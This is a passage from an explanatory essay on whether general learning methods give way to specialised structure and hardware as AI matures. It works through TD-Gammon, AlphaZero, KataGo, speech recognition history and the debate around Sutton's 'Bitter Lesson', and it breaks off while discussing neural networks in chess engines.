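# Do general-purpose learning methods give way to specialised structure and hardware as AI systems mature?

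## What does it mean for a general method to give way to specialised structure?

In artificial intelligence, a general method is a procedure, such as search or learning, that applies to many domains and improves with more computation. A domain is a bounded class of problems, such as chess or speech recognition. Specialised structure is any part of a system that helps in one domain or one kind of computation and is useless or harmful outside it. People often describe the history of the field as a series of victories for general methods over domain knowledge, the facts and rules about one domain that programmers write into a system by hand. Engineers later added specialised structure to many of the winning systems.

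An early case is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built around 1990 and that learned by playing against itself. At first it received only the rules and the number of checkers at each location on the board, and it began with random moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that after 200,000 games the program had reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from records of expert games, and its inputs included hand-crafted "features", numbers that encode concepts experts use. Tesauro then gave those same features to TD-Gammon. With them, it far surpassed every earlier backgammon program, and in 51 games against three of the world's best players it lost only about a quarter of a point per game. Later versions came closer still to the top human players, but they also had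 more training and a short look-ahead, so the features do not account for all of the improvement.

Go programs have a similar history. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which still learns from random self-play but has inputs for Go tactics and small code changes that finish decided games sooner.

When Tesauro added the features, the learning procedure stayed the same, and the finished program could still play only backgammon. But applying the method to another game had previously required that game's rules, and now it also required someone who knew which concepts matter in the game.

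### Search, learning and the machines that run them

A search program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and chooses the move that leads to the best position it can force. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it also needs an evaluation function, which Plaat (2026) defines in *Learning to Play* as a function that assigns a numeric score to a board position. Alan Turing proposed combining the two for chess in 1952, and Deep Blue still did so when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The search method carries over easily from game to game, while programmers traditionally put their chess knowledge into the evaluation function. Searching further ahead quickly takes much more computation, since each additional move multiplies the number of positions by 30 to 40 in chess and, because of the dice, by several hundred in backgammon.

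Learning lets a program adjust its own evaluation function from experience. TD-Gammon's was a neural network, a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a fixed range. The weights determine what the network computes, and learning consists of changing them. Tesauro used this rule:

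w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

w stands for the weights and Y(t) for the network's estimate, at move t, of how the game will end. The small number α sets the size of each correction, and ∇Y(k) is the direction to shift the weights to raise the estimate at move k. If the position looks better one move later, the rule raises the previous estimate. It also raises earlier estimates, by amounts that shrink by a factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each move further back. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). The method is general, whatever the network learns, because nothing in the formula refers to dice, checkers or a board.

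Training a model changes its weights, while running it, also called inference, uses it with the weights fixed. The two can take very different amounts of compute, or calculation, which researchers often count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Training used 5,000 specialised processors to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to adjust the program's networks. The finished program played its matches on four.

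Infinitely many rules fit any set of examples, so a learner needs assumptions that favour some rules over others before it has seen the data. These assumptions are called its inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Because every learner needs such a bias, no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose, according to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). Each will generalise better on some kinds of problem than on others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes biases that are hard restrictions, which rule solutions out, from those that are soft preferences, which leave every solution available but favour some of them.

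Even AlphaZero, which its designers call generic, had a bias of this kind, so generality is a matter of degree. Its convolutional network applied the same small pattern detectors at every point on the board. This suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

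A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program as a sequence of simple instructions, but fetching and interpreting one instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation such as an addition, according to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*. A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations in parallel, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. It is much faster when the same calculation repeats across a lot of data, and slower when each step depends on the one before. A single-purpose chip has the calculation built into its circuits, so it avoids most of the overhead of fetching and interpreting instructions. For example, Darwin, a chip design for comparing gene sequences, completes in one clock cycle a step that takes an ordinary Intel processor about 37 cycles.

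### Where the structure sits, who made it and what it fits

People arguing about general and specialised AI tend to conflate three questions. Where in the system is the specialised part? Did people design it, or did it emerge from training? Is it specialised for a domain, such as chess, or for an operation, such as matrix multiplication, the arithmetic on tables of numbers that makes up most of a neural network's computation?

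*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed how researchers add prior knowledge to learning systems and found four points of entry: the training data, the set of functions the learner can represent, the learning algorithm and the final trained model. The list needs to be slightly different for systems in use. Knowledge can be in the inputs, the architecture (the layout of the network) or the trained weights, or it can be outside the network, in the surrounding software or the chip. TD-Gammon, for example, had some of its knowledge in software. Backgammon players can offer to double the stakes, and Tesauro never trained the network to decide when to do so. Instead, he fed its estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s.

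The location of specialised structure matters partly because it affects how hard the structure is to undo. A programmer can delete an input feature and retrain the model, but a chip's owner cannot edit the finished chip. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* estimates that a specialised chip made with leading-edge technology cost about $80 million as of 2018.

Either people or the learner itself can create the structure. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, observes that experts typically supply a learner's bias by hand, and shows mathematically that a learner can find a suitable bias itself if it can practise on enough related tasks. Something like this also happens within a single task. When Tesauro examined the weights of the network that had seen only the raw board, he found patterns that roughly matched useful features an engineer might have designed.

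The distinction matters for Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods eventually beat hand-built knowledge as computation grows cheaper. A network that learned many backgammon patterns through training is not a counterexample, because people did not write those patterns in.

The last question, whether the structure fits a domain or an operation, is easiest to see in hardware. Darwin fits one domain. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and the tensor cores in NVIDIA's GPUs were built for AI, but their circuits fit matrix arithmetic, so people can use them for many other kinds of work. Hung-Wei Tseng, in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, lists research projects that have used them for database queries, Fourier transforms (which break a signal into frequencies), physics simulation and cryptography. To do this, programmers have to recast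 their algorithms as matrix operations and accept low numerical precision.

| Specialised part | Where it sits | Who made it | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon's added features | Inputs | People | Backgammon |
| TD-Gammon's doubling formula | Surrounding software | People | Backgammon |
| Leela's encoding of the squares | Architecture | People | Chess |
| AlphaZero's chess network | Trained weights | Training | Chess |
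| Darwin | Chip | People | Gene alignment |
| Tensor cores | Chip | People | Matrix multiplication |

Leela is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a version that uses a chess-specific encoding of board positions. Its inputs also build in the symmetry between White and Black, so the network does not have to learn it.

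Separating these questions resolves some disagreements. For example, someone who says that AlphaZero shows AI becoming more general and someone who says it shows AI becoming more specialised can both be right, because a single algorithm learned three games while running on chips built for matrix arithmetic.

### Four outcomes

Specialised structure may replace a general method entirely, doing the whole job without learning or search. In some simplified backgammon endgames, for instance, a program can play perfectly by looking positions up in a table. This does not work for the full game, which has more than 10^20 positions.

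In a weaker form of giving way, specialised structure may only supplement the general method. TD-Gammon, for example, still learned by self-play when it was given hand-designed features. A specialised part is a supplement if the system still works without it, even if it performs worse or costs more to run.

A general method can also produce the specialised part. Silver and colleagues ran one algorithm on chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes in chess positions and returns chess moves, so it cannot play shogi.

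A general method can also absorb the specialised part by learning to do without something that people used to supply. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on human games and some hand-crafted Go features. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AlphaGo Zero dropped both and played better, and that a later successor, MuZero, no longer needed the rules for its look-ahead because it learned a model of the game during self-play. In such cases, removing the hand-made part does not hurt performance in the end, and can even improve it.

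These outcomes can overlap. AlphaGo Zero absorbed the hand-made features but also produced a network that was good only for Go, so the specialisation moved from the programmers' code into the weights. The outcomes also aren't permanent. Wu put Go-specific inputs back into KataGo because they made learning faster, which suggests that whether a feature counts as absorbed depends partly on how much compute the builder has.

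Strictly speaking, a general method gives way only when something replaces it. Much of the debate uses the phrase more loosely, for any case in which the best system relies on specialised parts, even if those parts only supplement the general method.

### Maturity, and why cost begins to matter

A system is mature when its task is stable, demand for it is large and its builders have already made the easy improvements. Each condition makes specialisation more attractive. A part fitted to today's task loses its value if the task changes. Large demand spreads the fixed cost of designing the part over many uses. While the general method is still improving quickly, builders often do better to wait before specialising.

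*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* estimates how long a specialised chip keeps its advantage as CPUs improve. When CPU performance per dollar grew by 48% a year, a twofold advantage would have disappeared in under two years. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, it lasts about nine. By the article's estimate, the slowdown cut the number of chips a buyer must need to recoup the cost of designing one that is twice as fast from about 1,000,000 to about 81,000. The same reasoning plausibly applies to software, since few people will spend months tuning a program if next year's general model will outperform it without tuning.

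Early in a technology's life, builders tolerate great waste to find out whether a machine can do the task at all. Once it can, and many people want it, the price of each use starts to matter, because the developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more than on newer, specialised ones, a difference large enough at the upper end to decide whether a product is viable.

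Saving computation can also make a system more capable. TD-Gammon had time to look only two moves ahead (one by each side) during play. Tesauro expected that searching a third move would remove many of its technical errors in the endgame, but this would mean examining several hundred times as many positions. Faster code or a faster chip would have made the program stronger without any new knowledge of backgammon.

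The conditions for maturity do not always arrive together, and some kinds of specialisation can happen when they are only partly met. The rules of backgammon are stable, but demand for backgammon programs is modest, enough to justify a few hand-made inputs but hardly a specialised chip. Demand for gene alignment is much greater, because assembling one genome typically takes billions of alignments, each the same short calculation.

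## What does Sutton's "bitter lesson" claim, and what do its critics answer?

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and developed the family of learning rules that TD-Gammon used. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods eventually outperform hand-built knowledge. He calls the lesson bitter because general methods kept beating the approaches researchers preferred.

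### The argument in four premises

The essay is informal, but its conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper. Its price falls exponentially, so researchers have massively more of it within a little more than the length of a typical project.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computation, even when they already have a great deal.
3. Knowledge that people build into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the knowledge can eventually hold the system back.
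4. In practice, building in knowledge gets in the way of using more computation. It takes up researchers' time, they become attached to it, and it complicates the system in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton's conclusion would be much weaker without the claim that built-in knowledge gets in the way. If such knowledge only stopped helping, a team could keep it, add computation and lose nothing, and the best system might well combine the two. Sutton concedes in his first paragraph that relying on human knowledge and relying on computation "need not run counter to each other". He says only that they tend to in practice, so the claim depends on the historical record.

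He also argues that the gains from built-in knowledge level off because the world is endlessly complex and people's ideas about how they think are too simple to capture it. He concludes that designers should build in methods for discovering structure and leave out built-in assumptions such as simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries.

### Speech recognition

Sutton takes his evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He describes a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others used newer statistical methods that did much more computation. He says the statistical methods won, and that deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.

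The record of the competition is more mixed. The programme's goals, set in 1971, were to build a system within five years that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time, and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems that Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built in response. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which shared hypotheses through a common database. Dragon, from 1974, instead used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of states, such as the successive sounds in a word, where each state follows the last with a certain probability. The program searches for the hidden sequence that best explains the recording. Over a range of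 tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for Hearsay-I, but it ran 5 to 10 times slower.

This fits Sutton's account, but Harpy, the system that met the goals in 1976, combined features of both. It kept Dragon's single network of permitted sentences and pronunciations but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Its speed came partly from beam search, which keeps only the candidates close to the best one at each step, and partly from compiling knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and the joins between words into the network in advance. On a 1,011-word task, Harpy's error rate for meaning was 5%, and it ran about ten times faster than the goals required. Hearsay-II, a more elaborate modular system, had an error rate of 16% with the same grammar and was 2 to 20 times slower. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a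 system faster as well as more accurate.

How much this damages Sutton's example depends on how the systems are divided into two sides. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups Harpy with Dragon because both looked for the best overall fit within one fairly simple model, while Hearsay relied on semi-independent experts. Sutton's side won if the systems are divided that way, but the contest is still poor evidence that a system can do without human knowledge, since Harpy's network contained so much of it.

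The following decades support Sutton better. Markov processes turned out to approximate the higher levels of language well enough, though linguists and AI researchers had doubted that anything so simple could represent them. Huang, Baker and Reddy identify statistical learning, backed by more computing power and training data, as the main force behind progress in speech recognition. In 1987, Sphinx-I became the first system to recognise speech from people it had not trained on, mainly because it had learned from many different speakers.

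Until about 2010, the best speech recognisers still used hand-designed summaries of the sound as input. Deep neural networks then did better, and researchers returned to more basic descriptions of the signal so that the networks could learn useful features. But many early deep systems kept the hidden Markov model and used its states as the categories the network had to recognise.

### Computer vision

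Early vision programs looked for edges, described objects as generalised cylinders (tubes that can bend and change width), or used SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive patches of an image. Sutton says researchers have discarded all these methods, and that modern networks perform much better using only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

The change took a long time. Rieck, in *The Better Lesson?*, points out that Yann LeCun described convolutional networks in 1989, but they did not overtake established vision methods until 2012, after GPUs had made them practical to train.

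Convolution is built-in knowledge, as it was in AlphaZero's network, so Sutton's example shows a system with less built-in knowledge beating systems with more. Researchers have since removed some of the remaining built-in knowledge. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, cites the Vision Transformer of 2020, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. It matched or beat the best existing systems after training on more than 300 million images. This supports the premise that built-in structure eventually stops helping, at least for developers who have that many images.

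### What the essay does not claim

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The "hard" reading, which some readers hold, is that scale is all anyone needs. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. Sutton accepts only the soft reading. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", as long as the algorithms scale with computation.

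The essay is also about where a system's knowledge comes from, and hardly about how narrow the system is. Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for search even though he acknowledges that it used special hardware and software. By that standard, neither a chip built for matrix arithmetic nor the patterns TD-Gammon taught itself would be a counterexample. KataGo's hand-made Go inputs come closer to being one, because people supplied the knowledge in them. But Sutton says such knowledge always helps in the short term, so the inputs would count against his claim only if they stayed useful as computation grew.

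Finally, he measures success by performance. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, argues that this is what divides the two camps. Researchers chose chess because they assumed a machine could master it only by thinking intelligently, as people do. Deep Blue won without doing so, and those researchers learned how to win at chess but little about intelligence.

### Brooks: the human work moves elsewhere

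The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objects that learning systems still need human ingenuity, which their builders have merely moved elsewhere. People design the network and the training procedure, and they prepare the data. In his example, a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error because they know that stop signs are red. This is hard for a network to learn because the relationship between an object's colour and a camera's pixels is very complex, and tens of millions of training images were not enough. Brooks argues that creating a training set to teach this relationship would build in knowledge just as much as programming the colour correction directly.

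Sutton never proposed doing without designers, however. He wants them to design methods that find structure, and a training procedure that works for images, speech and Go is far more general than a rule about stop signs. Labelled data are a stronger objection, because people have to supply large numbers of facts about a single domain. But Sutton criticises building in "how we think we think", and labels don't do that, because people can label an image "stop sign" without knowing how they recognised it. Brooks therefore shows that these systems still contain human knowledge, but not that the kind Sutton criticised is still useful.

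In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks now accepts that removing explicit models of speech sounds, edges and shapes was critical to the success of learning. But he points out that engineers still decide what form the input takes. Speech recognition software, for example, typically boosts the high frequencies that help distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and divides each frame into frequency bands. These techniques draw on work by telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs.

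This is better evidence against Sutton, because it suggests that some built-in knowledge does not prevent a system from making good use of computation. The processing takes little computation, and recognisers improved enormously while using it. But it may not be essential, because wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 system that Nottingham also cites, learns its own representation of speech from raw audio.

Brooks's remaining objections are about chip progress and energy use. In 2019 he cited computer architects who said that the time needed to double the computation on a chip was going from one year to twenty. He also noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. If computation stops getting cheaper, the premise of Sutton's argument no longer holds. So far developers have made up for slower progress in chips by spending more, but spending cannot grow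 exponentially forever.

Brooks concludes that researchers should consider all the resources a solution requires, including energy and human effort. By that standard, a specialised system that performs slightly worse than a general one can be the better choice if it takes far fewer resources to run.

### Nielsen: how long is "ultimately"?

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen asks what Sutton means when he says that general methods "ultimately" win. In undated rough notes, Nielsen points out that this could take 5 years or 100, so the lesson is little help to someone choosing a method for the next decade. Deep Blue's chess knowledge consisted of thousands of features, and Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

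Sutton's examples do not give a consistent timescale for the lesson. He writes of a period slightly longer than a research project, but by his own account success in Go came 20 years after chess, and the change in language processing took decades. Rieck argues that people learn the lesson in hindsight. In the 1980s, someone assessing convolutional networks could have projected the growth of computing power but could not have predicted GPUs. Without a clear timescale, the lesson is hard to refute, because when a specialised system is in the lead, a defender can always say that the general method needs more time. The lesson is more useful for asking whether a particular method would get much better with ten times the computation.

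Nielsen also asks why the lesson should apply only to AI. Nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator, and in factoring large numbers, better algorithms devised by people have brought far greater gains than faster chips. To the objection that these are not AI problems, he answers that this defines AI as whatever is difficult to do with conventional programming. A better reply is that people can specify arithmetic exactly, so a calculator doesn't need machine learning, but nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a cat.

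In some scientific problems, scientists know part of the answer exactly and have to learn the rest. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which represents quantum fields on a grid of points. Cranmer says traditional deep learning is almost hopeless for some of these problems but works when researchers build in the symmetries, the transformations that leave the physics unchanged. Without built-in symmetries, learning seems to need far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who says the same combination of domain knowledge and learning explains rapid progress in molecular dynamics and protein folding. Rezende suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

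This conflicts directly with Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out. A true physical symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so it does not become a handicap as computation grows, whereas a theory of how people recognise objects may be wrong and so prevent a network from finding something better. A reader commenting on Brooks's post made the general point that the trick is to encode knowledge that excludes incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do this. Sutton could still answer that such reliable knowledge is rare, or that enforcing it can slow a network. But if Cranmer's estimate is right, the savings could outweigh a good deal of added complexity.

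### Do large language models follow the lesson?

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of mostly human writing. Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build bigger models, but he doubts this approach. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he says that language models are clearly a way to use massive computation, but also to put in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. If so, he says, they will be another instance of the bitter lesson.

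Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems of that kind. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but the internet is finite. Developers hope to get around this limit with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls that "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. Developers training a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first need experts who knew what data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts.

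Rogers agrees that language models depend on human knowledge but doubts that any method can avoid this. A Go program can play itself any number of times, and the rules determine who won. A language model can produce more examples of what a summary looks like, but it cannot supply the facts that go into one. She concludes that when human knowledge is a large part of what a system models, people will always have to provide it. Her argument is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

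Others think Sutton is wrong to set the two kinds of learning against each other. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step towards solar panels. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications. Patel argues that this would not have worked without the reasonable starting point that human text gave the models. Trask similarly argues, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, that a system that imitates people saves the enormous computation it would take to rediscover what evolution and culture have already found.

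Sutton had already answered this in the interview with Patel. He says that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in practice it always has been, because people get locked into it. "Always" is too strong, since AlphaGo first learned from human games and its developers still went on to build a better program without them. Reinforcement learning has also improved language models that began with human text. These cases show that human knowledge need not prevent a team from adding a method that scales, though they don't refute his prediction that learning from experience will win in the long run.

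Whether language models follow the lesson therefore depends on what counts as human knowledge. Researchers did not write grammar rules into these models, so they fit the 2019 essay's argument against building in theories of how people think. But the models are not evidence that AI can do without the knowledge people have written down.

Sutton's recent interviews also show that he does not object to specialisation itself, since he expects a general method to produce specialised learners. He and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any system that learns about it, so each system must make approximations suited to the part of the world it encounters. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asks whether a single mind will be able to do everything, Sutton answers that there will be a single design but many minds.

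### What if computation stops growing?

Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and does not necessarily apply to the next. In the essay, he complains that most AI research has assumed that the available computation is constant, in which case human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". He thinks this assumption was a mistake because computation kept growing. But the assumption would be correct for a mature system whose compute budget has stopped growing, so by his own argument, adding human knowledge would become worthwhile.

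Limited computation can encourage builders to make a general method more efficient as well as to add domain knowledge. In speech recognition, Harpy's builders had a fixed limit on computation and met it partly by compiling knowledge in advance. Dragon Systems spent years developing a dictation program, aiming for the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. According to Huang, Baker and Reddy, the program stood out for its simplified algorithms, which offered a better trade-off between cost and performance.

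The prediction also depends on whether computation has stopped growing for training, for running the system, or for both. A speech recogniser on a phone may have a fixed amount of computation for each second of audio while its developers use more and more to train it. Learning can then continue to improve it without hand-written rules. The case for building in human knowledge is strongest when computation for both has levelled off, although better learning algorithms could still compete with it. If computation later became much cheaper, Sutton's argument would apply again, and the hand-built parts could start to limit the system's performance.

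## What happened in chess and Go after general methods won?

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a general search method with hardware and knowledge that were useless outside chess. The search method, alpha-beta, abandons a line of play once it can no longer affect the choice of move, a rule that isn't specific to chess. But the machine got most of its computing power from 480 custom chess chips, according to Hsu (1999) in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. It examined 100 to 200 million positions a second with these chips, and its evaluation function scored positions using about 8,000 hand-built features.

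Hsu originally wanted to know what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran about a thousand times faster. His team's Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, and in 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Deep Blue was more than a hundred times faster than Deep Thought. Its chips and chess features supplemented the alpha-beta search, which would still work without them but would run more slowly and evaluate positions less accurately.

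General-purpose processors later overtook the custom chips at searching chess positions, the only job the chips could do. Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop for ordinary CPUs, searched 70 million positions a second on 64 processor threads in 2017. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million a second on the fastest hardware, according to its release notes.

The hand-built chess knowledge lasted longer. As Silver and colleagues describe it, the 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated positions by adding up weighted scores for the pieces, pawn structure, king safety and many other features. Further rules determined which moves the search tried first and which it skipped, and a prepared book supplied the opening moves. Precomputed tables gave the perfect move in every position with six or fewer pieces, and in some with seven. The endgames in these tables are the only part of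 chess where specialised structure has completely replaced the general method, because the program can look up the answer.

### AlphaZero starts from the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero did without nearly all of this in 2017. A neural network takes in a position and returns two things: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The program then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have worked well so far. The proportion of the search that goes to each move gives a second, better set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays games against itself in this way and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

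l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pushes the network towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third discourages very large weights. The network thus learns to recommend at once what previously took a search to find. This is an example of amortisation, which means replacing a slow calculation with a learned response that gives a similar answer immediately.

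DeepMind gave AlphaZero some domain knowledge. It had a perfect simulator of each game's rules, which it used to look ahead and to score finished games. Its inputs and outputs reflected the grid of the board and the ways the pieces move. The designers also used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random exploration, and the typical length of a game to decide when to end it as a draw. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, AlphaZero trained slightly more slowly but ended with almost the same result.

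AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second. It also beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPUs and its opponents on 64 CPU threads, so these matches did not compare the methods on equal hardware. But they showed that a chess program can be strong without chess knowledge from people. Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong.

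The Go results suggest that AlphaZero could also do without using the game's symmetry. A Go position keeps its value if the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero left this out so that the same algorithm would suit chess, which lacks this symmetry, and it still beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. However, that version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for only three days, and DeepMind trained others for much longer, so the match does not show that using the symmetry had no benefit.

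AlphaZero is the clearest example in chess of a general method replacing specialised structure, because its network learned to evaluate positions without a hand-written evaluation function. Silver and colleagues thought that some of the conventional chess techniques would probably make AlphaZero stronger, but they left them out to study learning from self-play alone. Developers who mainly wanted strong programs or cheaper training had no reason to exclude such techniques.

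### KataGo puts some Go knowledge back

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play by the same basic procedure as AlphaZero. At each step of a search, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average predicted result of the continuations searched after the move, P(c) is the network's probability for the move, and N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it. The second part is large for moves with a high P(c) that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more. After each game, the network learns to predict the result and how strongly the search favoured each move, as in AlphaZero.

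Wu wanted to reduce the computation that AlphaZero's method needed. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of that method, had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth as much. With both programs searching 1,600 continuations per move, KataGo then won 239 of 400 games.

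Wu measured how much each of six changes contributed by removing them one at a time and training for about two days, a method called ablation. The last column of the table shows how many times longer training took to reach the same strength without that change.

| Component | What it does | Useful for | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches fully on a quarter of turns and briefly on the rest, so more games finish | Many domains | 1.37 |
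| Forced exploration and pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training targets | Many domains | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Gives the local pattern detectors a summary of the whole board | Many domains | 1.60 |
| Reply prediction | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | Many domains | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | Trains the network to predict who will own each point, and the final score | Go | 1.65 |
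| Go features and optimisations | Adds inputs about tactics and safe territory, and shortens finished games | Go | 1.55 |

Multiplying all six factors gives about 9.1. The four general changes multiply to about 3.6 (1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30), and the two Go-specific changes to about 2.6 (1.65 × 1.55). Most of the measured improvement therefore came from better general methods, but Go knowledge still cut the compute needed for training by more than half.

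The ownership and score targets work because the result of a game is a very crude training signal. A loss doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but comparing the program's predictions of who would own each point with the final board shows exactly where it was wrong. Wu expected readers to be surprised that the targets kept helping after the early stages of training, but they still helped when the test runs had reached roughly the level of human professionals.

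Whether these targets count as Go knowledge is debatable. Wu draws the general lesson that when an outcome is made up of smaller events, it helps to train the network to predict those events too. Someone still has to identify the events in each domain, so the targets are specific to Go even though the idea is general. Counting the targets as general would lower the domain-specific factor to 1.55.

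The Go inputs are more clearly domain knowledge. They mark stones with few liberties (adjacent empty points), stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder (a long forced sequence), and areas that a player can hold even if the opponent moves any number of times in a row. After the same amount of computation, the run without these inputs or the endgame optimisations was 161 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the stronger player's expected score is about 72%.

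These figures are less exact than they look in the table. Multiplying the factors assumes that the changes do not overlap, and two-day runs cannot show whether the Go inputs would still matter after months. The product also explains only part of the fiftyfold saving. Wu suspects that several techniques would have shown larger effects in longer runs, and attributes some of the remainder to engineering differences. The ablations also did not test everything KataGo did, such as training small networks first and moving to larger ones as it improved.

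Still, the Go-specific parts are clearly supplements, since KataGo learned without them, but more slowly. They also did not make KataGo narrower than other Go programs. Most reproductions of AlphaZero could play on only one board size under one set of rules. Wu varied both during training, so a single KataGo network can play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 under several sets of rules.

### A small network for ordinary processors

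In chess, developers instead added a learned part to a conventional program. Silver and colleagues noted that earlier alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never been able to compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluation functions. They suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks better because it averages many estimates, which cancels out some of their errors, while alpha-beta can carry the largest error back to the choice of move.

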